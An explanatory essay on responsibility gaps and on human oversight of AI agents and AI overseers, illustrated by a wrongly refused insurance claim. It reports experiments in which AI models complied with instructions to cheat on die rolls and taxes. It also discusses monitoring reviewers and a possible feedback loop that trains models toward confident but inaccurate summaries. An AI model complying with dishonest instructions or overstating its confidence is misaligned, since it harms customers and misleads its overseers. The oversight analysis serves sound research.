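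Schulzke takes the first approach in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, a reply to Sparrow, arguing that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. A company also has a hierarchy, in which some people decide to buy the checker, some set its instructions, and some decide how many refusals a person will review. An investigator can ask whether each of them did their job properly. This is a good way to find fault that a vague reference to "the system" would hide, but it helps less with the careful insurer, where everyone did their job properly.

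Daniel Tigard also denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can expand to include new kinds of participants, such as AI systems. People can learn to criticise and correct an AI overseer, but the customer would still need a person to explain why the insurer relied on it.

Peter Königs argues instead that believers in the gap have not made clear when it occurs or why it would be a problem. If the insurer pays the claim and repairs the checker, it may not seem to matter that nobody deserves blame, since society copes with storm damage that is nobody's fault. But a storm does not act on anyone's behalf, whereas the insurer chose to have machines make its decisions and saves money by doing so. A customer can reasonably expect more from the insurer than from the weather, even if that is something other than blame.

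John Danaher goes further and suggests that a gap can sometimes be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and leaving them to a machine might spare a person the guilt. That might be a reason to automate some decisions about who gets a scarce organ, but this reasoning does not apply to an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a pipe.

### Agency laundering

Sometimes a person or organisation is responsible but uses a machine to make it look as if nobody is. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this agency laundering. Someone obscures their responsibility by having a technology or process take some action and letting it keep others from demanding an account of the result. Rubel, Castro and Pham discuss cases such as Facebook's automated suggestions to advertisers and the use of risk scores in criminal sentencing.

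AI overseers are well suited to agency laundering because their reviews reassure people. With an AI checker, an insurer can say that a separate system reviewed the refusal and found that it complied with company policy, instead of only that its computer made a mistake. In the burst pipe case this would be true, and it would sound enough like an independent review that many customers would give up. But the same company built both systems, and the checker never looked at the disputed fact.

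A gap is real if it remains after reasonable efforts to close it, so one way to tell it from a manufactured gap is to ask why the principal lacked control or foresight. If the insurer could have sampled unflagged refusals but preferred not to know what it would find, its ignorance is culpable. The insurer's answers to questions are also a clue. A careful insurer can describe what it did to prevent wrongful refusals and what it failed to notice, while one that is laundering its agency will keep referring the customer to the checker's approval.

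### Volunteering to be responsible

If there is a real gap, perhaps someone could volunteer to fill it. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person of high enough rank accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if only this agreement connects that person to the harm. In return, the person enjoys the social prestige of the office. An insurance company could likewise have a director sign a statement accepting responsibility for everything its claims agent and checker do.

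This works well for compensation, since people can agree to pay for losses they did not cause, as insurers do. But Champagne and Tonkens also want the volunteer to accept blame and punishment, which is much harder to defend. It is fair to blame a careless director whether or not the director signed anything. Signing doesn't make it fair to blame a director who was not careless, just as confessing doesn't make an innocent person guilty. The arrangement could also create overseers who take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

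Kiener has defended a milder version, in which a person takes on *answerability* by declaring, even after the harm has happened, that they will answer for it. The declaration works somewhat like a promise. Once a director tells the customer "I will answer for this", the director owes the customer an explanation and perhaps an apology. The customer may insist on these or let the matter go, so they have some say in what happens next, which they lacked all winter. The volunteer must have had some part in developing or using the system, because an answer from a stranger would mean little and might be insulting.

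The weakness of this proposal is that directors can choose not to make the declaration. A company could require directors to accept answerability as a condition of the job, but then the duty would come mainly from the job and the declaration would add little. Kiener also acknowledges the objection that nobody can create responsibility where none existed just by declaring it. His more recent answer is that some responsibility already existed before the declaration.

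### Answering without fault

Kiener develops this answer from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver was sober and attentive, the lorry was in good order, and he could not have foreseen the accident. Kiener thinks that the driver must still answer for it. He holds that people are morally answerable for a harm if they

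- caused it or contributed to causing it, and
- had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

He calls this *strict moral answerability*, because neither condition requires fault. It differs from strict liability in law, under which a person may be convicted or have to pay compensation however careful they were. A driver who is strictly answerable must give an answer, but he can escape blame by showing that he took care.

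To show that the driver owes one, Kiener asks what would be wrong if he treated the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Most people would find this callous, and it would hurt the parents further. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do something they had a reason to do, the reason persists and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For example, parents who fail to take their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least say sorry. The driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone. He can no longer act on it fully, but he can face the child's parents, explain what happened and assure them that he took care.

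Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. Perhaps the driver should speak to the parents out of kindness, which does not require him to be responsible. But the parents seem to have a right to hear from the driver, while they would have no right to demand the same kindness from a passer-by. Strict answerability explains this difference.

David Shoemaker thinks that people answer only for what reflects their judgment, so he holds that the lorry driver who hit a child has nothing to answer for. In his account, a harm reflects a person's judgment if they still stand by their reason for acting, or if it makes sense for them to change how they make decisions so that it does not happen again. The driver had no reason for hitting the child, and because he drove well he has nothing to change. Shoemaker adds that people can answer for a harm only if they were able to respond to the reasons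 against what they did and had an opportunity to do so in the situation. When the harm is unforeseeable, they have no such opportunity.

Baum and colleagues answer Shoemaker with an argument from Kiener, who accepts that both ability and opportunity are necessary but counts an earlier chance to take precautions as an opportunity. A driver who has the brakes tested is already responding to the reasons against hitting people, even if he never gets the chance to brake. Similarly, a principal has an opportunity each time it sets an AI agent's limits, reviews its work or revises those limits. The careful insurer had one whenever it tested the checker or sampled refusals.

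Shoemaker might respond that the earlier opportunity makes people answerable only for their precautions, not for the harm. This has some force, since the driver used his earlier opportunity perfectly well. But for automated oversight the disagreement matters less than it seems to. When a customer first complains, nobody outside the insurer knows whether it was careful, and the customer has to ask to find out. The two views give different answers only after everyone agrees that the insurer was not at fault. Kiener thinks the customer is still entitled to hear this from the insurer, just as the parents are entitled to hear it from the driver even if they already know what happened. This seems a reasonable demand, since the customer spent the winter in a damp house because of a decision made in the insurer's name.

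### Too many people to ask

If strict answerability is right, the usual problem with AI is an abundance of responsibility. Kiener imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol designed its software, which speeds up when it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet surfaces. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, because neither one's contribution excuses the other. Even a small contribution is enough to create this duty to answer, though a larger one may strengthen it.

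His view excuses people whose mistakes made no difference. If Carol had instead designed a backup system that would have failed in the same situation, but the car crashed before using it, she would not have to answer for the crash.

These distinctions are useful when there are several AI overseers. Suppose the insurer buys two checkers from different suppliers, and both miss the wrongful refusal. The refusal went through only because both failed, as in the case of the fog and the tyres, and neither supplier can excuse itself by pointing out that the other's checker missed it too.

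Kiener's account is harder to apply to a checker that misses a refusal, because the checker only fails to stop the refusal, whereas Carol's software made the car speed up. He sets aside responsibility for omissions, although overseers fail mainly by omission. His account probably needs an extra condition under which people with a duty to prevent a harm can be answerable for failing to prevent it, as most people already think lifeguards can. Kiener notes that dropping the causation requirement altogether could make even more people answerable.

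The customer cannot question every engineer, tester and director who contributed to the refusal, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unfair. Kiener thinks it can help if someone volunteers to answer, because this gives others permission to start with that person instead of picking one at random. Baum and colleagues regard the order in which people answer as a practical question for governance, easier to solve than a case in which nobody is responsible.

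### Who answers for which failure?

Baum and colleagues distinguish four situations, or "constellations", in which an AI agent causes harm while working under rules its principal set in advance. The examples in the last column adapt them to the refused claim.

| Situation | Who answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The principal set reasonable rules and reviewed the work properly, but harm happened anyway | The principal, without blame | The careful insurer tests and samples, but one wrongful refusal gets through |
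| The principal was negligent in setting the rules, reviewing the work or revising the rules | The principal, who may also deserve blame | The insurer ignores complaints and never looks at unflagged refusals |
| The rules and the review were reasonable, but the system failed to follow the rules | The provider | The insurer instructs the checker to verify every classification, and it does not |
| Several agents or several principals were involved | Left open | The insurer combines a claims agent from one company with a checker from another |

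More than one row can apply to the same refusal. If the checker ignores an instruction to verify classifications, both its provider and the insurer must answer for that, even if the insurer was careful. Each owes a full answer, so the customer does not have to work out their shares of responsibility.

Baum and colleagues exclude the last situation from their paper because it involves interactions among the agents as well as between each agent and its principal. But AI overseeing AI always involves at least two systems, so their account does not directly cover most automated oversight. If a claims agent comes from one company and its checker from another, the first supplier may warn in its instructions that the agent sometimes misclassifies damage, and the second may state that the checker compares classifications with policy. Both might then truthfully say that their product worked as described,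 because the fault lies in the combination, which neither of them designed.

The account extends fairly easily to this case. Whoever combines two systems becomes responsible for making sure that they work together. The insurer combined them, so it should answer for the combination. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody designed the combination. For instance, a customer's own AI agent might negotiate with the insurer's and accept a settlement far below what the policy promises, while an AI overseer on each side finds nothing wrong. Each principal can answer for its own agent and overseer, but neither set the rules for the negotiation. Unless a court or regulator gives someone that job, the customer may get a good answer about each side's systems and still have no explanation for the low settlement.

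### Is an answer enough?

Even a full answer may disappoint someone who wants a person to blame. Oimann and Tollon suggest in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the dispute over gaps continues an old philosophical dispute about how much attitudes such as resentment and blame matter. People who think responsibility is mainly about giving and receiving reasons can be satisfied if someone is answerable, but those who think it is mainly about deserving blame or resentment will say a gap remains whenever nobody deserves them.

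Kiener challenges the second group to explain what blame would add once society has a fair and workable way of making people answer. He accepts that blame is appropriate if the answers reveal fault, but he doesn't think people should set out to find someone to blame. Danaher gives a reason to think they might do so anyway. He argues that people who suffer harm want to punish a wrongdoer, and that robots may leave a "retribution gap", in which nobody is a suitable target for punishment. Victims may then punish an unsuitable one. Kiener's article offers no evidence about how victims respond to answers without blame, so it is hard to say who is right.

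An answer from someone who is not at fault can also tell a victim less than they hope. Sparrow says that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who is responsible and what their reasons were. Strict answerability can identify someone, but that person's reasons may be for a different decision. A commander can explain why the army used the weapon, but cannot give a reason for bombing these particular soldiers. The careful insurer can explain why it relied on the checker, but cannot give a good reason for refusing this claim, because there wasn't one. An honest insurer would say that the refusal was a mistake, which the customer may find more satisfying than a clever defence of it.

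The customer will also want money. An insurer that gives a full explanation and an apology but does not pay for the burst pipe has not done enough. Baum and colleagues say that their account identifies people the customer can make a claim against, but does not settle who must pay compensation.

An answer is also worth less the more often the same thing has happened to other people. The lorry driver can tell the parents that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, and if that is true, it may be all he can say. The careful insurer can write something similar to the first customer whose wrongful refusal its checker missed. By the time it sends the same letter to the hundredth, it has known for some time what the checker misses, and the customer is right to blame it.

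## Can a human in the loop carry the responsibility?

An organisation that needs somebody to answer for its AI overseers can assign a person to supervise them, an arrangement often called a human in the loop. In the burst pipe case, the insurer already has a claims manager who reviews whatever the checker flags. After the customer falls ill, the insurer might also have the manager approve every refusal. Whether the manager would then be responsible depends on what the manager can actually do and how well people do this kind of work.

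### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a human overseer is effective if and only if the person has

- *causal power*, the power to change what the system does or what follows from it;
- *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to see when to step in and how;
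- *self-control*, the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

A stop button that does nothing gives the person pressing it no causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option", and they would say the same of a right to object in a workplace where nobody acts on objections. People can also lose self-control because they are exhausted, or because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

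On this account, a person is morally responsible for reducing the risk if and only if they meet the first three conditions. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also wants to do the job well. A well-meaning overseer who cannot be effective isn't responsible either, so an organisation cannot make up for weak oversight by naming someone to take responsibility for it.

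If the claims manager had the authority to reverse any refusal, the manager had causal power over the burst pipe claim but no epistemic access, because the claim never appeared on the manager's screen. Nothing suggests that the manager lacked self-control. The manager's intentions were probably fine too, although a bonus for keeping payouts low would create what Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict. The lack of epistemic access is enough on its own to make oversight of this claim ineffective, and more authority would not have helped.

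Sterz and colleagues say that preselecting cases usually helps overseers, because with fewer cases they can study each one more closely. But in the burst pipe example, preselection also hid the case that mattered, so it is safe only if someone has measured what it leaves out.

The conditions also apply to earlier decisions, such as a manager's failure to sample unflagged refusals or the directors' choice of the flag-only arrangement.

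If the manager has to approve every refusal, the plumber's report is on the screen and the manager can reject the refusal. This meets all four conditions in principle, but people in such jobs often lack the knowledge and attention that the conditions require.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines automation in industrial plants and on flight decks. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. One of these is taking over in an emergency, which requires more skill than usual, but the operator's skills fade without use. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

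Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by running plants manually, and that their successors would not have those skills. The same could happen in insurance. A manager who spent ten years assessing claims may know that a pipe with old corrosion can still burst suddenly, but a successor who has only approved an AI system's decisions may not know this.

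The operator's other task is to watch for faults. Vigilance studies have shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and people stop watching an alarm that has worked well for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

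Checking is even harder if a company installed a computer because it decides better and faster than people. The operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." That is too strong for the burst pipe claim, which a competent person could have assessed in a few minutes. The manager would instead struggle to read the thousandth plumber's report as carefully as the first.

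### Do people catch the mistakes?

Many governments have relied on human oversight anyway. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". An agency can technically comply with a "solely" rule by having an official rubber-stamp each decision. The seven documents that required "meaningful" involvement didn't define the term precisely, though they suggested that the person should be able to understand the algorithm, disagree with it and consider all the relevant information.

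Green argues that most research shows people cannot provide the protection these policies promise. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. It causes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they follow its bad advice despite evidence against it. If an insurer's manager looks only at flagged cases, errors of omission are built into the procedure, because the manager never sees wrong decisions that aren't flagged. If the manager had to approve each refusal instead, the main danger would be errors of commission.

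Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. People also overrule algorithms when they shouldn't. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust that output more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

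Some of the evidence is more favorable. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed. Most of Green's evidence concerns single outputs, such as a risk score or a face match, from systems in use before 2022. A claims manager today could ask an AI agent why it chose "slow leak" and get an answer in plain English, which might expose the mistake or make it more convincing.

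Green also objects that organisations promote an algorithm as better than human judgment, then defend it by pointing out that a human has the final say. This objection would apply even if people were better at overseeing algorithms. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that assesses job seekers, but when the public grew concerned, it described the algorithm as just a "second opinion". An insurer does something similar if it justifies its claims agent by the hours of human assessment the agent saves, then assures customers that a person has properly assessed every refusal.

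### Approval fatigue and lost skill

AI agents add to these problems because they take many steps and keep asking for permission. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw on other people's research to argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people confirm one request after another until they stop paying close attention. The same person is often trying to get a job done with the agent while guarding against the harm it might do.

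Experienced software developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. They treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes automated tests. People adopt these shortcuts because they work much of the time. A loan reviewer who approves three hundred of an agent's proposals in an eight-hour shift has at most 96 seconds for each, and would find such shortcuts hard to resist.

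Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who use AI heavily get less practice at weighing evidence, and that beginners may never acquire the expertise they would need to take over. The evidence for this is less direct. For instance, they cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is quite different from auditing insurance claims. The general claim that unused skills fade is much older and better supported.

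Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor oversight could make AI systems harder to oversee. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a model did well, and may train on it. If tired people approve confident summaries without checking them, training could favour confident summaries over accurate ones. They present this as a potential feedback loop and have not shown that it happens.

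### Repairing the job

Their remedies include changes to the software and to the working day, and several would be easy to try in a claims department. The manager could record a view of each claim before seeing the AI system's decision. Someone would then have had to read the plumber's report before seeing the words "slow leak" on the screen. Some research has found that making people think first improves their decisions, but also that they like such systems less. Recording a view first would also take nearly as long as assessing the claim without AI, so an insurer might do it only for refusals.

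Mitchell and colleagues also suggest reducing the number of approvals by letting an agent act alone within set limits and grouping related actions for a single review. They recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. Bainbridge had already suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training, because the work gives operators little practice. A company that automated to save money may find this hard to accept.

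Managers can also measure how well the oversight works. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for signs such as shorter reviews with no change in the approval rate, and planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Suppose the insurer plants 20 invented wrongful refusals in a manager's queue and the manager stops 12. The manager's estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. The insurer would need many more planted cases to learn much about one manager, though it could combine results across a department.

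Such tests have drawbacks. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Telling staff that some cases are tests may reduce this loss of trust. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge individual performance.

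Planted errors would also help settle who is at fault when a real one gets through. If one reviewer misses errors that colleagues with the same workload usually catch, that reviewer owes an explanation. If nearly everyone misses them, the job is badly designed, and it would be unfair to blame whoever was on duty.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who think none of this is necessary because overseers will adapt to agents as people did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. They agree that better explanations and logs could help, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read them. One of their suggestions is a "guardian agent" that watches the overseer for signs of fatigue.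 The insurer would then have another AI system to monitor the person who supervises the AI overseeing the claims agent.

Other proposals aim at the overseer's intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that people are more likely to want to do the work well if it is stimulating, gives them some autonomy and lets them see that their contribution matters. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, propose training in moral judgment. Each participant writes down the risk in an AI system that seems most serious and recommends a way to reduce it, then reads the answer aloud while the others listen and take notes. Crafa and Scantamburlo tried the exercises with a company, a group of researchers and a group of students. Such training might help a manager decide whether a sick customer deserves an exception,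 but it cannot help with a claim the manager never sees.

### The moral crumple zone

A person can be blamed for a failure they had little chance to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

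At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. Other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had left a recurring fault in the pipes unrepaired for weeks and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Elish objects to treating the operators' mistakes as the whole explanation, without denying that they made the accident worse.

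Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. For part of the descent the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings and stopped announcing a stall, so when a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Elish points out that certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

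People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain. The public also did not learn of the accidents until nearly two years after the first, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident.

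A manager who sees only flagged claims is rather like the Therac-25 technician, with no sign that anything is wrong, whereas one who has approved the refusal is more like the pilot, because there is a record that the manager could have said no and didn't. Having the manager approve every refusal might therefore do more to assign blame than to prevent wrongful refusals. An Allianz executive's statement that ultimate responsibility rests with a claims professional is fair to that employee only if he or she has the time, information and authority to disagree.

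Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said that the technology had not failed, despite having admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but that does not excuse the people who chose to give them such a system.

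Elish describes how the public assigns blame, not who deserves it or who is legally liable. Calling the blame unfair requires a separate standard, which the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues provide. The Flight 447 pilots had the power to save the plane, at least at first, but the warnings and controls left them confused about what the plane was doing.

### Do overseers feel responsible?

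Faas and colleagues studied the same question from the overseer's side in their drone experiment, in which an AI system left different groups with six, four, two or one selectable action. Of the two papers on the experiment, *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes the design more fully. In each of ten rounds, participants watched a 40-second video, and in its last ten seconds an alarm announced an emergency such as strong wind or a failing battery. They then had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing at once.

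In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI system never removed it. Participants with one option were therefore left with the correct action. They were the only group to choose more accurately, and they also decided faster. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. The single-option group felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options, and these differences grew over the rounds. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous made better decisions, though perhaps doing well made them feel more autonomous.

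The finding that people with a single option felt less responsible comes from one self-report question. After the tenth round, in which every action led to a crash, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

Participants also rated the responsibility of the AI system and its developer, but the paper reports these results inconsistently. According to the abstract, neither rating differed between groups. The results section reports no significant difference for the developer, but a significant one for the AI system between people with one option and people with six. It is therefore unclear whether people without a choice shifted responsibility to the AI system or just felt less responsible themselves.

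Faas and colleagues conclude that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But nobody had a meaningful choice in the round they were asked about, since every option ended in a crash. People with several options still felt more responsible, probably because one option had worked in each of the previous nine rounds. This suggests the appearance of a choice is enough to make people feel responsible. An employer could exploit this by giving an overseer several buttons that make no difference, and the overseer might accept the blame when something goes wrong. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such pseudo-choices.

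### Safer decisions, fewer choices

The experiment illustrates a trade-off between safety and human responsibility. If an AI system can reliably identify the right action, the safest design blocks all the others, but then the person only presses the one button that still works. Leaving the choice open keeps the person responsible but allows some crashes that the AI system would have prevented. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight should be required at all when a safer design removes the overseer's responsibility and doesn't benefit from their involvement.

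One reply is that removing bad options does not reduce a person's responsibility as long as a real choice remains. The study found no significant difference in how responsible participants felt between those with two options and those with six. The reply is also plausible outside the laboratory. A surgeon is still responsible for an operation if the hospital refuses to stock a dangerous instrument.

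In the experiment, however, accuracy improved only once people had no choice left. Research on conformal prediction, which Sterz and colleagues cite, is better evidence that people can keep a choice and still decide more accurately. In this method, the machine offers a short list of answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. If the list has only one answer, the machine acts alone; otherwise, a person picks from the list. On some tasks, people who had to choose from the list were more accurate than people who could choose freely.

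Even so, a 95% guarantee allows up to one list in twenty to leave out the right answer. The person then chooses among options that are all wrong, as the participants did in the tenth round. Letting people reject the whole list helps only if they notice that the right answer is missing. Participants in the drone experiment could reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

It is also hard to say what makes a choice real. Faas and colleagues say that oversight would become ineffective if the AI system left a person with one suitable and one unsuitable action. Yet in their two-option group, one action saved the drone and the other crashed it. The difference must be that the wrong action was tempting, since the researchers kept as wrong options the mistakes people had made most often in an earlier study. A choice seems real, then, if finding the right option takes judgment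 and the person has enough information to find it.

An insurer could reasonably let the AI system block refusals of claims it classifies as clearly valid, but forbid it to block payment of claims it classifies as clearly invalid. The worst result of the first restriction is that the insurer pays some claims it does not owe. Under the second, the manager could not have helped the customer with the burst pipe, even after reading the plumber's report.

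### When people give the instructions

The overseers discussed so far want to prevent harm, but people who delegate to AI may want it to do things they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. The experiments tested delegated tasks, not oversight, so the results apply mainly to those who set an AI system's goals.

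In their main task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to write the exact rule for each roll, and about 50% when they chose example data to train the machine. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

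According to Köbis and colleagues, this happens because people find cheating morally easier when they can get a machine to do it without telling it how. A director who would never write "refuse valid claims" might happily tell a claims agent to keep payouts as low as possible. The director could later say, perhaps sincerely, that nobody asked for wrongful refusals.

In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI agent. The die-roll task gave no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people, and the difference was small in a similar task about declaring income for tax. But when the instructions called for full cheating, the AI models complied about 60% to 95% of the time, while people complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5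 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating to the user's instructions reduced compliance the most.

These refusals are a reason to keep people in the loop even if those people are poor at spotting errors. An assessor ordered to turn down valid claims can refuse, complain or tell the regulator. Employees have more to lose than participants in an experiment, so fewer might refuse. But an insurer that replaces all its assessors with AI agents loses even the few who would, unless it has built agents that will refuse the same order.

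## Which governance decisions could be delegated to AI, and which should stay with people?

The US Congress has long delegated decisions to agencies because it has neither the time nor the knowledge to approve every drug or set a limit for every pollutant. The agencies' specialists write binding rules and decide individual cases. Caputo compares these agencies to AI systems because both are hard to supervise in two ways. An agency understands its field better than the legislators and judges who oversee it, and it may drift from its purpose, for instance because the industry it regulates has captured it. Administrative law tries to contain these risks while keeping the benefits of expertise, and Caputo asks which of its rules could do the same for AI.

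### Limits on the mandate

The US Congress cannot give away its power to make laws, but it can leave details to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court explained that Congress must make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The case concerned a fund that subsidises communications services for groups such as rural and low-income households. Congress had set no numerical cap on what the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could collect from phone companies, requiring only that the amount be "sufficient". The Court held that "sufficient" sets both a maximum and a minimum, because Congress had also specified whom the fund should help and what kinds of service it could pay for.

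An AI system's instructions could meet the same test. Suppose the insurer lets an AI system choose which refusals the claims manager re-examines. An instruction to "choose sensibly" sets no boundary. A better one would tell the system to send enough refusals for review to keep wrongful ones below 1%, use at most 200 staff hours a month, and never leave out a whole category of claim.

Courts apply the test loosely. A Harvard Law Review article, also called *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, describes the doctrine as "remarkably lax" and notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both in 1935. The insurer should be stricter than the courts because agency staff usually have some sense of what Congress would not tolerate, and the insurer can't assume the same of an AI system.

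The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, suggests that the Court can keep a lax test because it has found other ways to restrain agencies. In 2024 it ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. For AI, the parallel would be that a system should not make the final decision about what its own instructions allow.

Another restraint is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it takes a step of extraordinary economic or political significance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a law allowing the President to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not allow tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's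 *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

Caputo suggests that some AI governance decisions, such as setting critical risk thresholds or rules for autonomous AI in the military, may be important enough for similar treatment. People would have to design these rules themselves, or give an AI system substantial instruction and oversight. The first option goes further than the doctrine, which lets Congress delegate a major question if it does so explicitly. The doctrine may be more useful as a guide to handling vague instructions. If the insurer tells its claims agent to "reduce losses from flooding", and the agent could read this as permission to refuse every claim from a low-lying town, the agent should have to stop and ask.

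*FCC v. Consumers' Research* also dealt with a delegation closer to automated oversight. The FCC relies on a private company to estimate the fund's costs and the phone companies' revenues each quarter. The FCC reviews the estimates and publishes the resulting charge, which takes effect unless the FCC changes it further within 14 days. The Court allowed this because the company only makes recommendations and the FCC keeps the final authority.

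An AI system that recommends decisions for a person to approve is similar on paper to the FCC's process, but the person may have far less time to review each decision. The FCC has two weeks to reconsider one charge, whereas the loan reviewer described earlier had three hundred proposals to approve in a day. When reviewers don't have time to object, their silence is poor evidence that they approve.

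### Reasons, records and public comments

Judges often cannot tell whether an agency's technical conclusion is right, but they can check how the agency reached it. They ask whether it considered all the evidence in the record and gave reasons for its decision. In "hard look" review, they also examine whether it thought seriously about the evidence and the alternatives. In a 1983 case that Caputo cites, the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must also give its true reasons, not plausible ones it thought of afterwards.

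Caputo argues that AI systems should also give reasons and follow set procedures, so that people who cannot judge a decision's substance can still judge the process. This would have helped in the burst pipe case, where a reviewer who knew nothing about plumbing could have sent the refusal back because the checker had never considered the plumber's report.

Before adopting a rule, an agency normally publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to them. This process is called notice and comment. Caputo wants AI systems that make governance decisions to consider public input and address it rationally. People affected by a rule often know things that its drafters don't. If the insurer had published its test for slow leaks, a plumber might have pointed out that a corroded pipe can still burst suddenly.

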